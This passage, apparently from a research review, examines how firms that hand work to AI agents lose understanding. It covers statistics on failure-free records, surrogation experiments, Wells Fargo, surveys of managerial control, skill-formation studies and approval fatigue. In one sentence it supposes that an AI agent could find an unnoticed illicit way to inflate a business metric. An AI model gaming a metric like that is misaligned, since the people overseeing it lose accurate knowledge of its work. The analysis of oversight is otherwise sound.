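The comparison with debt is useful because the savings come at once and the costs come later. It is misleading because a borrower knows how much is owed and when, while a company does not know the size of its capability debt. If the company never needs the lost skills, it has saved money. Rohde's paper draws together existing research, mainly on software, and does not measure the debt. It also relies partly on studies in which AI-written code needed a lot of correction, and models have improved since then. But better code makes masking more convincing, because managers have even less reason to keep people who could do the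 work themselves.

### How much a clean record proves

If a company trusts an agent because it has never failed, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this rule for drug trials with more than 30 patients in which nobody suffered a particular harm. It also recommends that reviewers check how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm.

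Suppose the insurer's agent has handled 3,000 claims without sending medical records to the wrong person. It could still make that mistake in one claim out of 1,000, or 20 times a month. Only about 150 of the 3,000 claims were unusual, so the failure rate for unusual claims could be as high as 2%.

The rule holds only if the cases are independent and resemble those to come. If an agent treats every lost suitcase alike, the thousandth is hardly a new test. If the 3,000 claims were really 30 kinds of claim, each repeated a hundred times, they would provide closer to 30 cases' worth of evidence, and a failure rate of 10% would be possible.

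A second opinion from a similar model also adds less than it seems to. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a paper on software development with agents, notes that repeated attempts by one model share its blind spots. Different models can make the same mistakes too. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

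Records also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito found that the interviewing agent's reliability shifted even between the updates its developers had logged. They estimate that uncertainty about its reliability grew as large as the biggest change around any update in only about five weeks, though they warn that this figure is imprecise.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a more flexible test that calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next case will bring a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The limit stays valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough. But the test cases must be independent samples of the work the agent will do, or the developer must be able to correct for the difference. When the furniture retailer cuts its return period from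 sixty days to thirty, its old cases no longer meet that condition.

### Are good outcomes enough?

Organisations have always depended on things their leaders do not understand, so it may seem odd to demand understanding when the results are good. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) considers this objection as it applies to research. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on, and doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works.

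Gan and Gan's simulation also supports the objection. Over a long period that includes failures of the checker, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. If all errors do equal damage, the organisation with the strongest checker does better overall, even though its staff have lost most of their skill. Maintaining understanding also takes time and money, so a company may be better off letting it go.

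Heidari and Mohseni reply that earlier losses of this kind usually left the knowledge with other people. When physicists stopped building their own instruments, instrument makers still knew how, and physicists could question them. But AI can take over a whole task, including the checking, and leave no one who understands it.

Their argument is about the scientific community, and applying it to companies is an inference. A company can lose knowledge that survives elsewhere. The furniture retailer could hire a delivery scheduler from a competitor, if competitors still employ any. Its agent's supplier may understand the software very well, but probably doesn't know why the warehouse can't load wardrobes on a Friday. The reply is therefore fairly weak when a single company automates, but much stronger when the whole industry does so at the same time.

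Even Heidari and Mohseni would allow some findings to be used before they are understood. They would let doctors use a treatment that has worked in trials, as long as researchers label it as not yet understood. They want people to start by explaining the findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse. Gan and Gan similarly accept that an organisation may need few or no skilled people in reserve if it has another good check, can safely pause the work or can get outside help in time.

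Good outcomes are probably enough, then, for an agent that writes the retailer's product descriptions, because customers soon notice a mistake and the retailer can restore last week's text. They are not enough for an agent that prices long-term insurance, because the company may sell thousands of policies before the claims show that the price was wrong. Delivery scheduling falls in between, because the manager hears about broken promises within days but cannot stop deliveries for long. She therefore needs someone who can take over quickly.

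Keeping such people can be affordable. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker would raise its costs by about 15% if it kept enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any failure.

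## Experiments and surveys on managers and their metrics

Accounting researchers have used experiments to study how readily managers take figures at face value, and mostly surveys to study whether debating the figures helps. Both questions matter if good figures can hide a loss of understanding. The subjects supervised other people or made the decisions themselves, so applying the findings to AI agents is an inference.

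### When a metric replaces the goal

The furniture retailer wants customers who are satisfied enough to come back. It cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it counts resolved cases. If its manager began to treat the resolution rate as satisfaction, she would choose whatever raised the rate without asking whether customers were happier.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this habit surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. They explain it by attribute substitution, a theory from psychology in which people faced with a hard question (are our customers satisfied?) answer an easier one instead (did the score go up?). In two experiments, managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal surrogated more than those whose pay depended on several measures of the same goal. One likely reason is that several measures can disagree. If the resolution rate rises while repeat purchases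 fall, the retailer's manager has to think about what she is trying to achieve.

*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) tested how pay affected 80 people recruited online. Each played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant who had to cut costs. A consultant offered nine alternative treatments. All kept the water within the acceptable range but could lower its quality, which might harm people who were very old, very young or ill. Half the participants received a fixed sum worth $5 whatever they chose, and the others received 20% of the plant's savings.

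Akinyele numbered the options from one to nine and treated higher numbers as more surrogation. The average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with a share of the savings, a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and wanted maximum savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, and told the other half that it was flexible and would listen to warnings. This made little difference (6.03 against 5.58), though with 40 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

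The result for pay is weaker evidence of surrogation than it seems, because a participant who earned a fifth of the savings could know that the cheapest treatment was worse for the city and still choose it for the money. But other experimenters have found that surrogation persists after they remove the incentive, so greed cannot fully explain it. Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams found in 2021 that managers may surrogate on a measure simply because they receive it, even if their pay does not depend on it. So a manager on a fixed salary who checks one dashboard figure every morning is also at risk.

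Surrogation can contribute to a loss of understanding, though it is not one itself. If the retailer's manager forgets that the resolution rate is only a stand-in for satisfaction, a higher rate looks like success to her, and she has less reason to ask why it rose.

### What reduces surrogation

In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler went on to test whether giving managers a say in strategy reduces surrogation. Managers who helped choose the strategy surrogated less, but to the researchers' surprise, those who only deliberated about it showed no such improvement.

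The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a regular meeting is enough, which is a problem for interactive control because it relies heavily on discussion. The comparison is imperfect, since deliberating about a strategy differs from questioning last month's figures with colleagues, and the managers Simons studied also revised their plans as a result of their debates. If the retailer's directors discuss the agent's resolution rate every month but the software supplier decided what the agent should aim for, the discussion may do little to remind them what the rate is supposed to represent.

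*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2023) studied flexible measurement systems, which let managers change or add measures as their needs change. A 2 by 2 experiment compared flexible with inflexible systems in fast-changing and more stable business environments. The managers made decisions about investing in new products. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was changing fast and choosing one investment meant giving up the benefits of another (an opportunity cost).

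UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the example of a car maker that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. If customers begin to care more about after-sales service, a flexible system lets managers add a measure of it. The researchers think flexibility works because it prompts managers to ask whether a measure is still appropriate, which reminds them that the measure is not the strategy.

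If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from the manager's own thinking about the measure. A company could ask an AI agent to review its measures every month and update them as the market changes. The measures might improve, but managers would lose the chance to think about what the measures were for. Another drawback of flexibility is that managers who can change their measures can pick flattering ones.

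Writing an explanation seems to have a similar effect. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes an experiment by Jeremiah Bentley, published in 2019, in which people who had the chance to explain their decisions in writing distorted those decisions less to suit the measure and surrogated less. The article illustrates surrogation with a technical support desk that tries to close as many tickets as possible per shift when the aim is to solve people's problems quickly and reliably. The retailer's resolution rate is a similar measure. Its manager might benefit from writing the commentary in her monthly report herself, but people now give this sort of task to an AI.

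Brain imaging also suggests that mental effort reduces surrogation. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found less surrogation among people who showed more brain activity and took longer to respond. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments on choosing a strategy and explaining decisions, which required people to do more of the thinking.

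Some companies encourage surrogation on purpose. Reinking, Arnold and Sutton studied 27 managers and executives and found that executives designed dashboards so that the managers below them would treat the measures as the strategy. The operational managers believed that measures tailored to their work improved performance. This is plausible, since a warehouse supervisor may do well to concentrate on loading lorries on time, provided someone higher up remembers why this matters and notices when it no longer does. In an AI-run operation, the agent can pursue the measure continuously, so much of the manager's remaining work is to remember what the measure is for.

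### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked its progress by cross-selling, measured as the number of accounts per customer. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent, according to UNSW BusinessThink.

Many people blamed Wells Fargo's problems on its incentive pay, according to NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, a summary of a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article by Michael Harris and Bill Tayler. The article argued that "the real source of Wells Fargo's problems was measurement", as quoted in CUSO Magazine's *the monster lurking in your data* (2021). On this account, employees began to maximise the cross-selling figures once the bank tracked them daily, and incentives, a permissive culture and intense pressure then made the problem worse. Government Executive's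 *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) points to the bank's ambitious sales targets. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* replied to Harris and Tayler that such arguments excuse the leaders who choose and use the metrics, and compared the arguments to "blaming speedometers for drunk driving".

These explanations are compatible, and surrogation probably accounts for only part of what happened. Employees who opened accounts behind customers' backs knew that this did not build relationships, so pay and pressure explain their conduct better. Surrogation better describes any manager who took the growing number of accounts as proof that relationships were getting stronger. The bank later replaced its single measure with several customer-focused ones, a change that the results of the 2012 experiments support.

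Many Wells Fargo employees knew that the bank's sales metric was false because accounts were being opened without customers' consent. Anyone who asked them in confidence might have found out. If an AI agent had discovered this way to raise the metric, there might have been no employee who knew about it, and the bank would have had to find it in its records.

### Surveys of interactive control

Researchers have mostly used questionnaires sent to managers to test whether debating figures improves results. Bedford (2015) reviews some of this work in *Management control systems across different modes of innovation*. Abernethy and Brownell (1999) found that hospitals that were changing strategy performed better if they used their budgets interactively.

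Bisbe and Otley (2004) studied mature, medium-sized manufacturers. Simons's theory suggests that when managers use control systems interactively, their debates should produce more new ideas and therefore more new products. Bisbe and Otley did not find this general effect, but new products did more for a company's performance when its managers used control systems this way. For example, if two manufacturers each launch ten products a year, the one whose managers debate the sales figures may notice sooner which products need a lower price or a different market.

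Bedford's own survey is much larger. He drew a random sample of 1,500 Australian companies and business units with at least 100 employees and A$20 million in revenue, then removed 107 that did not fit. Of the remaining 1,393, he got 911 to agree to take part, and 421 returned the questionnaire, 400 of them with usable answers. One senior manager in each company rated, on scales from one to seven, how top managers used budgets and other performance measures. The same person rated the company's financial performance, sales growth and market share.

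Bedford expected the best form of control to depend on how a company innovates. He therefore grouped the companies by whether they mainly refined existing products and processes, mainly searched for new ones, or put a lot of effort into both. Two further groups had no strong emphasis, and he left them out of the tests. The table shows the main results. A positive coefficient means companies with more of the practice reported better performance, after allowing for their size, their age and conditions in their markets.

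| What the company emphasised | Practice | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Refining what exists | Diagnostic control | 0.31 |
| Refining what exists | Rules on what staff must not do | 0.26 |
| Searching for something new | Interactive control | 0.32 |
| Both | Heavy use of diagnostic and interactive control together | 0.22 |
| Both | A larger gap between the use of the two | −0.24 |

All five results are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The last two become weaker when Bedford tests them together, so it isn't clear whether companies that do both need a lot of each kind of control or just a balance between the two.

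In this survey, among companies that mostly refine what exists, better performance was associated with diagnostic control and not with interactive control. A company that automates routine work could fairly cite this finding in its defence, since answering customer enquiries mostly involves that kind of refinement. Bedford sensibly explains that these companies already understand their processes, so they can set precise targets, and that constant debate would take up managers' time and weaken the targets' authority. But like Simons's explanation of why companies could leave costs to exception reports, this assumes that people in the company understand the work, which may no longer be true of an AI-run operation.

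Companies do not seem to choose their controls as the theory recommends. Bedford found no significant difference between the refining and searching companies in how much they used each kind of control. Companies that scored high on diagnostic control also tended to score high on interactive control, which makes it harder to estimate each one's separate effect.

A smaller survey is more directly relevant to the danger of watching only for exceptions. For *Performance Measures and Short-Termism*, Marginson, McAulay and colleagues (2009) sent questionnaires to 284 senior managers at one large telecommunications company and received 100 usable replies. They asked the managers how far they would sacrifice long-term benefits to meet short-term targets, and how they used financial measures and non-financial ones such as customer satisfaction.

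Managers who made more diagnostic use of non-financial measures were more willing to sacrifice the long term, while those who made more interactive use of them were less willing. Financial measures showed no effect, though the managers' answers did not separate the two uses of these measures clearly enough to test them well. The result challenges the common advice to cure short-term thinking by adding measures of quality or customer satisfaction, which may not help if managers only check them against a target. The retailer's manager checked the resolution rate, a non-financial measure, in this way.

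Marginson and colleagues suggest that diagnostic control encourages people to report what their superiors want to hear, because missing a target threatens their self-esteem. This part of the explanation does not apply to an AI agent, which has no self-esteem to protect in this sense, but it could still apply to the manager who passes the agent's figures to the board and would rather not reopen a question that seems settled.

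### A company that changed its habits

*From diagnostic to interactive style of management control* (Martínez Ramos and Gutiérrez Hidalgo, 2003) studies a ceramics company whose board used to discuss exhaustive reports every month. After a crisis in 2000, the board created new reports based on non-financial indicators. It met weekly to go through them, spending long hours on the results and the questions they raised, and most of the company's middle managers took part.

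The researchers classify the old monthly discussions as diagnostic, even though the board held them regularly and the reports were thorough. A company can evidently discuss its figures every month and still fall short of interactive control. The retailer's directors should remember this before counting a monthly look at the agent's dashboard as questioning it.

The case shows that managers may begin to question figures only after something has gone wrong. It does not establish that weekly questioning helped the company recover, because the board changed its indicators, how often it met and how many people were involved at about the same time, and some companies recover from a crisis anyway.

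### How the surveys measured control and its effects

The surveys rely largely on what managers say about themselves. In Bedford's survey, the same person rated the company's controls and its performance, so a manager who thought well of the company could rate both highly and make them seem related when they were not. Bedford ran a statistical check and concluded that this problem was not serious, and he cites studies in which managers' ratings of performance matched objective figures fairly well. There is less reason to trust the ratings of controls, because managers may sincerely believe that they challenge assumptions when they mostly agree. In 1991, Simons reduced this risk by asking subordinates to confirm what their bosses told him, which is harder to do with 400 companies.

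A survey taken once also cannot show whether interactive control improves performance or performance affects how much companies use it. Successful companies may have more time for long meetings. Poor results can also lead to more debate, as they did at the ceramics company. If many struggling companies respond this way, a survey will make interactive control look less useful than it is.

Researchers also disagree about what "interactive" means. In 2007, Bisbe, Batista-Foguet and Chenhall examined Simons's writings and identified five parts of the concept, which Bedford adopted. In effect, they reduced Simons's four conditions to three by treating face-to-face meetings and continual challenge as one. They then added two more, a focus on strategic uncertainties and top managers being involved in a way that helps and inspires subordinates without being invasive.

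They argued that these parts jointly define interactive control and need not occur together, so leaving one out changes the concept. Bedford asked one question about each part. Marginson and colleagues used seven questions from an earlier survey by Henri. The two surveys may therefore have measured somewhat different practices under the same name.

Adding up the parts can also hide a lack of debate. A company that scores six on four parts and five on the fifth has a total of 29. So does a company that scores seven on four parts and one on face-to-face debate. The two look equally interactive, although the second hardly debates its figures. An AI-run operation could easily resemble the second company, with executives who study the agent's figures every day but nobody in the room to contradict them.

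None of these studies measured understanding. The surveys recorded performance, innovation or short-term thinking, and the experiments recorded whether people confused a measure with a goal. Anderson and Kimball (2019), in *Evidence for the feedback role of performance measurement systems*, studied individual decision-makers rather than whole companies, but they too asked whether people who use such systems perform better.

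The lack of a measure of understanding matters especially for AI agents, because debate could improve a company's results in several ways. Managers may come to understand the business better, subordinates may work harder because their bosses take an interest, or departments may coordinate better after meeting every week. An AI agent is unlikely to work harder because its boss takes an interest, and agents can exchange information without a meeting. An AI-run operation would therefore gain less from interactive control than Bedford's figures suggest if much of the improvement in his companies came from motivation or coordination. It might gain more if the improvement came from understanding, because it has fewer other sources of understanding.

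Recent work on AI agents also studies stand-in measures, but for a different purpose. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) adapts a long-standing question from medical statistics about whether a cheap early measurement can replace the outcome that matters to patients. It examines programming agents whose work a fixed automated judge scores step by step, and tests whether these scores help predict a hidden final result once a developer already knows the agent's visible result and cost. A manager can use such a test to judge whether to trust a metric, but even a metric that passes does not show her why the agent succeeded.

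Survey researchers could test one part of understanding, the ability to predict, at modest cost. They could ask each manager to forecast the effect of a planned change, then compare the forecast with the next quarter's figures. If managers who debate their figures made better forecasts than managers who wait for exceptions, that would support Simons's theory much more directly than another rating of company performance would. Researchers could also use the same survey to compare managers of human teams with managers of AI agents.

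## Experiments on what people understand of work done with AI

Experiments on people who work with AI come closer to measuring understanding than the surveys of managers do. Researchers let people finish a job with an AI system, then take the system away and test what they know. Many participants have been programmers, because researchers can easily check both a program and its author's knowledge of it.

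### Learning a new tool with a chat assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as counting seconds while other functions run. Half the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. The researchers gave everyone 35 minutes and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

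The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%) and roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred such experiments.

This did not show in the output. All 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. The AI group was also slightly faster on average, though the difference was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. A manager who saw only completed tasks and times would have preferred the AI group.

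The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin made this comparison after the fact, so it is less certain than the overall result, but they offer a plausible explanation. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to solve them, while the typical participant with AI met only one. The AI users therefore got less practice in correcting errors, the skill they would most need if they later had to supervise an AI's code.

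Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
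| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups in the first and last rows both let the AI write the code. People in the last row then asked follow-up questions, which took a few more minutes, and scored more than twice as high as those in the first. But the last row includes only two people. Participants also chose their own way of working, and those who ask good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. An experiment that assigned these habits at random would show whether asking questions caused the higher scores.

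Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores. Making staff copy out an agent's decisions would probably add little to their understanding.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior engineers. The AI group did worse at every level of experience, so the result is probably not limited to beginners, though all the participants were new to Trio.

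Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies showed that it is hard to keep people from using AI during a test. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings only reduced this to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. An employer who tests staff with a questionnaire may similarly get answers produced by AI.

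Shen and Tamkin cite two studies of other office work. In one, by Wu and colleagues, people wrote better performance reviews and welcome emails with AI, but did not keep the improvement when they later worked alone. In the other, by Wiles and colleagues, consultants without technical training could do data analysis with AI, but not after they lost access to it. In both studies, people did better work with AI but did not learn to do it on their own, and their employer could easily have mistaken the AI's help for the employees' skill. Neither result means that people became worse than they were before.

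### When an agent writes the code

Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn even less from agents than from chat assistants, because agents leave them less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent by asking 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each change. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. No group worked without AI.

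The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But they scored much lower on twelve questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They were worse at recognising what was in the code and at saying what parts of it were for. The researchers did not find the same disadvantage on questions about how the page would behave if someone changed a line. On the three tests of understanding, then, the agent users could explain less, but the evidence that they could predict less is weak.

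The students then had to add features to their page without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better than the others because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code, the agent users did worse. Good output can therefore partly make up for poor understanding for a while, because well-built code is easier to extend.

Students had also taken a web programming skills test beforehand. More skilled students built better pages with the chatbot, but nearly everyone who used the agent built a good page. Among agent users, skill made no clear difference to page quality, though it still made a difference to comprehension. Managers often judge whether people know their job by the quality of their work. This experiment suggests that quality is a much weaker sign of that knowledge when people work with an agent.

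Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied whether people can find faults in work that has already passed its tests. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short program alone and another with a chat assistant. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then planted four errors in each, and five in a program the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them without help.

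| Program | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants knew the AI-assisted program less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. Writing it with AI saved them about ten minutes, and they spent only half a minute longer looking for errors, so in time alone, using AI seems worthwhile for such a small program. However, they also missed more errors, and a missed error in a real company could take far more than ten minutes to deal with. They did not use the saved time to check the AI's code more thoroughly. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", and ten admitted that they had looked the code over only superficially.

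Memory accounted for part of the difference. Participants said they had spotted 59% of the errors they found in their own program by remembering the original code, compared with 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted one. People can remember a line of code without understanding it, but both memory and understanding help someone who has to repair a fault at short notice.

Not every experiment finds a difference. Oertel and colleagues mention one by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people understood code about equally well with and without AI. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

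### Whether people notice

The research organisation METR ran a trial with early-2025 AI tools, in which experienced developers worked on their own large open-source projects. Rohde reports that they were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up the ones they accepted.

The 19% figure is out of date because AI tools have improved greatly since then. Balepur and colleagues also note that METR's researchers acknowledged flaws in the method, such as selection bias. Selection bias can arise if, for example, the developers who benefit most from AI refuse to join a trial that may require them to work without it. In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the design of its experiment.

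The more lasting finding is the gap between how fast people felt they worked and the speed METR measured. A company that asks its staff whether AI saves them time may get a sincere but wrong answer.

People seem to judge their understanding somewhat better. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants who rated their understanding higher found errors faster. But 18 of the 33 people who rated themselves reported the same understanding of the program they had written alone and the one they had written with AI, although participants on average knew the AI-assisted program less well.

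In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the students who used an agent recognised that they understood their code less well but still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". A company can't rely on people to slow down and study an agent's work just because they know they should, especially if it rewards them for finishing quickly.

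### Endoscopists before and after AI

The programmers learned too little about new work. Deskilling is a different problem, in which people lose an ability they already had after a machine takes over the task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system marks suspicious growths on the screen. After its introduction, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The comparison covered examinations without AI in the three months before the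 introduction and the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without AI, and the rate on days with AI was 25.3%.

After the introduction, the rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. Both are below the original 28.4%, and the combined rate was about 24%. Comparing only the two later rates would therefore make AI look helpful, even though the overall rate had fallen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way. Similarly, the furniture retailer might find that its agent handles refunds better than the remaining staff do, partly because the staff are out of practice.

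The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time per patient. The second period also had more male patients and a slightly lower average age. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Chance may also have contributed, because detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average.

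Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. Patients would suffer either way, but a doctor can probably correct a habit more quickly than relearn a skill.

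A newer and larger trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
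|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, which makes their results especially uncertain. The doctors also went through the periods in a fixed order, and those still learning may have improved with time alone.

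The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, an AI-run operation is more like the Polish centres, since its agent normally keeps running and people step in only occasionally. This comparison is an inference, because an endoscopist using AI still performs every examination, whereas an agent takes over most of the work.

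### Approving an agent's work

People who supervise agents often take part only when the agent asks for permission. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people tend to handle these requests badly because they have to pursue their own goal, check whether each step is correct, judge whether it is safe and foresee its consequences, all at once. After many requests, they stop reading closely and just press OK, as Xiankun Wu did. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue".

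People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues also draw on psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine approvals encourage the fast kind, and people do not easily switch to the slow kind when an unusual request arrives. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and, like the participant who said "tests pass, zap, done", assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

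Mitchell and colleagues also criticise displays that they think are built around the agent instead of the person. At the furniture retailer, such a display might show the agent's plan, the tools it has used, several paragraphs of reasoning and a button to approve a £90 refund. The manager would learn more from a display that showed the customer's wardrobe was the sixth from one batch to arrive with a cracked door. She could then stop the shipments, which she would not think to do if she were only judging whether the refund was reasonable.

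Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They base it on existing evidence and ran no experiment of their own. The evidence that people agree too readily with machines and lose concentration comes from decades of research, much of it on older kinds of automation. The evidence on agents is newer and more limited, and some of it consists of developers' own accounts. Testing the claim would require a study of people who approve an agent's work for months.

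Among the students who used an agent, six let its changes go through automatically by sending the next request, and they averaged 62% on the questions about their code. Seven accepted changes file by file and averaged 78%. Careful review may have helped, but the groups were small, and the second had also scored higher on the skills test beforehand (71% against 60%). Both groups averaged less than the chatbot users, who had written or adapted their own code.

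### From individual workers to managers

All these experiments tested people on tasks they had done or helped to do. A head of customer service may never have answered enquiries for a living, and may have learned how the work goes by talking to the staff. When an AI agent takes over the work, she loses that source of knowledge, even though her own skills are unchanged. None of the experiments examined this kind of loss, so applying their results to senior managers is an inference. Applying them to the specialists those managers rely on is safer.

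The programming experiments were also short, and their participants had little reason to care about the program afterwards. Someone who works with the same agent for two years might gradually learn its weaknesses, or might forget how the work was done before. The experiments used models that are now well behind the best. Better models make fewer mistakes, which leaves people fewer problems to learn from, but they may also give clearer explanations to those who ask.

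How much people retain may depend heavily on whether they expect to be questioned. Neither Oertel's nor Balepur's team told participants beforehand that it would test their understanding of the code. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who relied on an external aid did better at a task but worse in a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance, the harm to memory almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid. That was a simple memory task, but it gives some reason to hope that managers who regularly have to explain an agent's results would retain more than the participants in the two coding studies did.

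Finally, people can lose skill without losing understanding, or lack understanding without having lost skill. An endoscopist who misses more adenomas can still explain what an adenoma is and why it matters. The students with the agent had presumably not become worse programmers in under an hour, but they knew too little about the program they had just handed in. People can maintain a skill through drills, but they won't learn what the agent has been doing that way. A delivery scheduler who took over from the furniture retailer's agent on a Tuesday morning would also need to know what it had promised customers on Monday.

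## Measurements from software teams and AI laboratories

Software companies have handed more work to AI agents than most businesses, so they are the best place to see what happens when a whole organisation works with agents for a year or more. Their systems also record who wrote each change to the code, who approved it and whether anyone later undid it. These records are good evidence about output, fairly good evidence about people's attention, and only indirect evidence about understanding.

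Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the main code. Three recent studies use pull request records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied how much of the extra code produced with AI reaches users. Bodkin and colleagues counted reviewers' comments in open-source AI projects.

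| Study | Who and when | Comparison | Output | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company, January 2024 to April 2026 | Each developer before and after starting to use AI | Monthly pull requests per active developer up from 21.2 to 44.3 | Share that a person reviewed down from 89% to 68% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2022 to 2026 | New AI users and similar developers a year earlier | Coding activity up 180%, releases up 30% | No data |
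| Bodkin and colleagues | 2,135 projects from 224 organisations, early 2024 and October 2025 to June 2026 | Projects before and after coding agents became common | Code per regular contributor up 183% (median) | Comments per 1,000 lines down by 54% to 64% |

### More code, but not much more software

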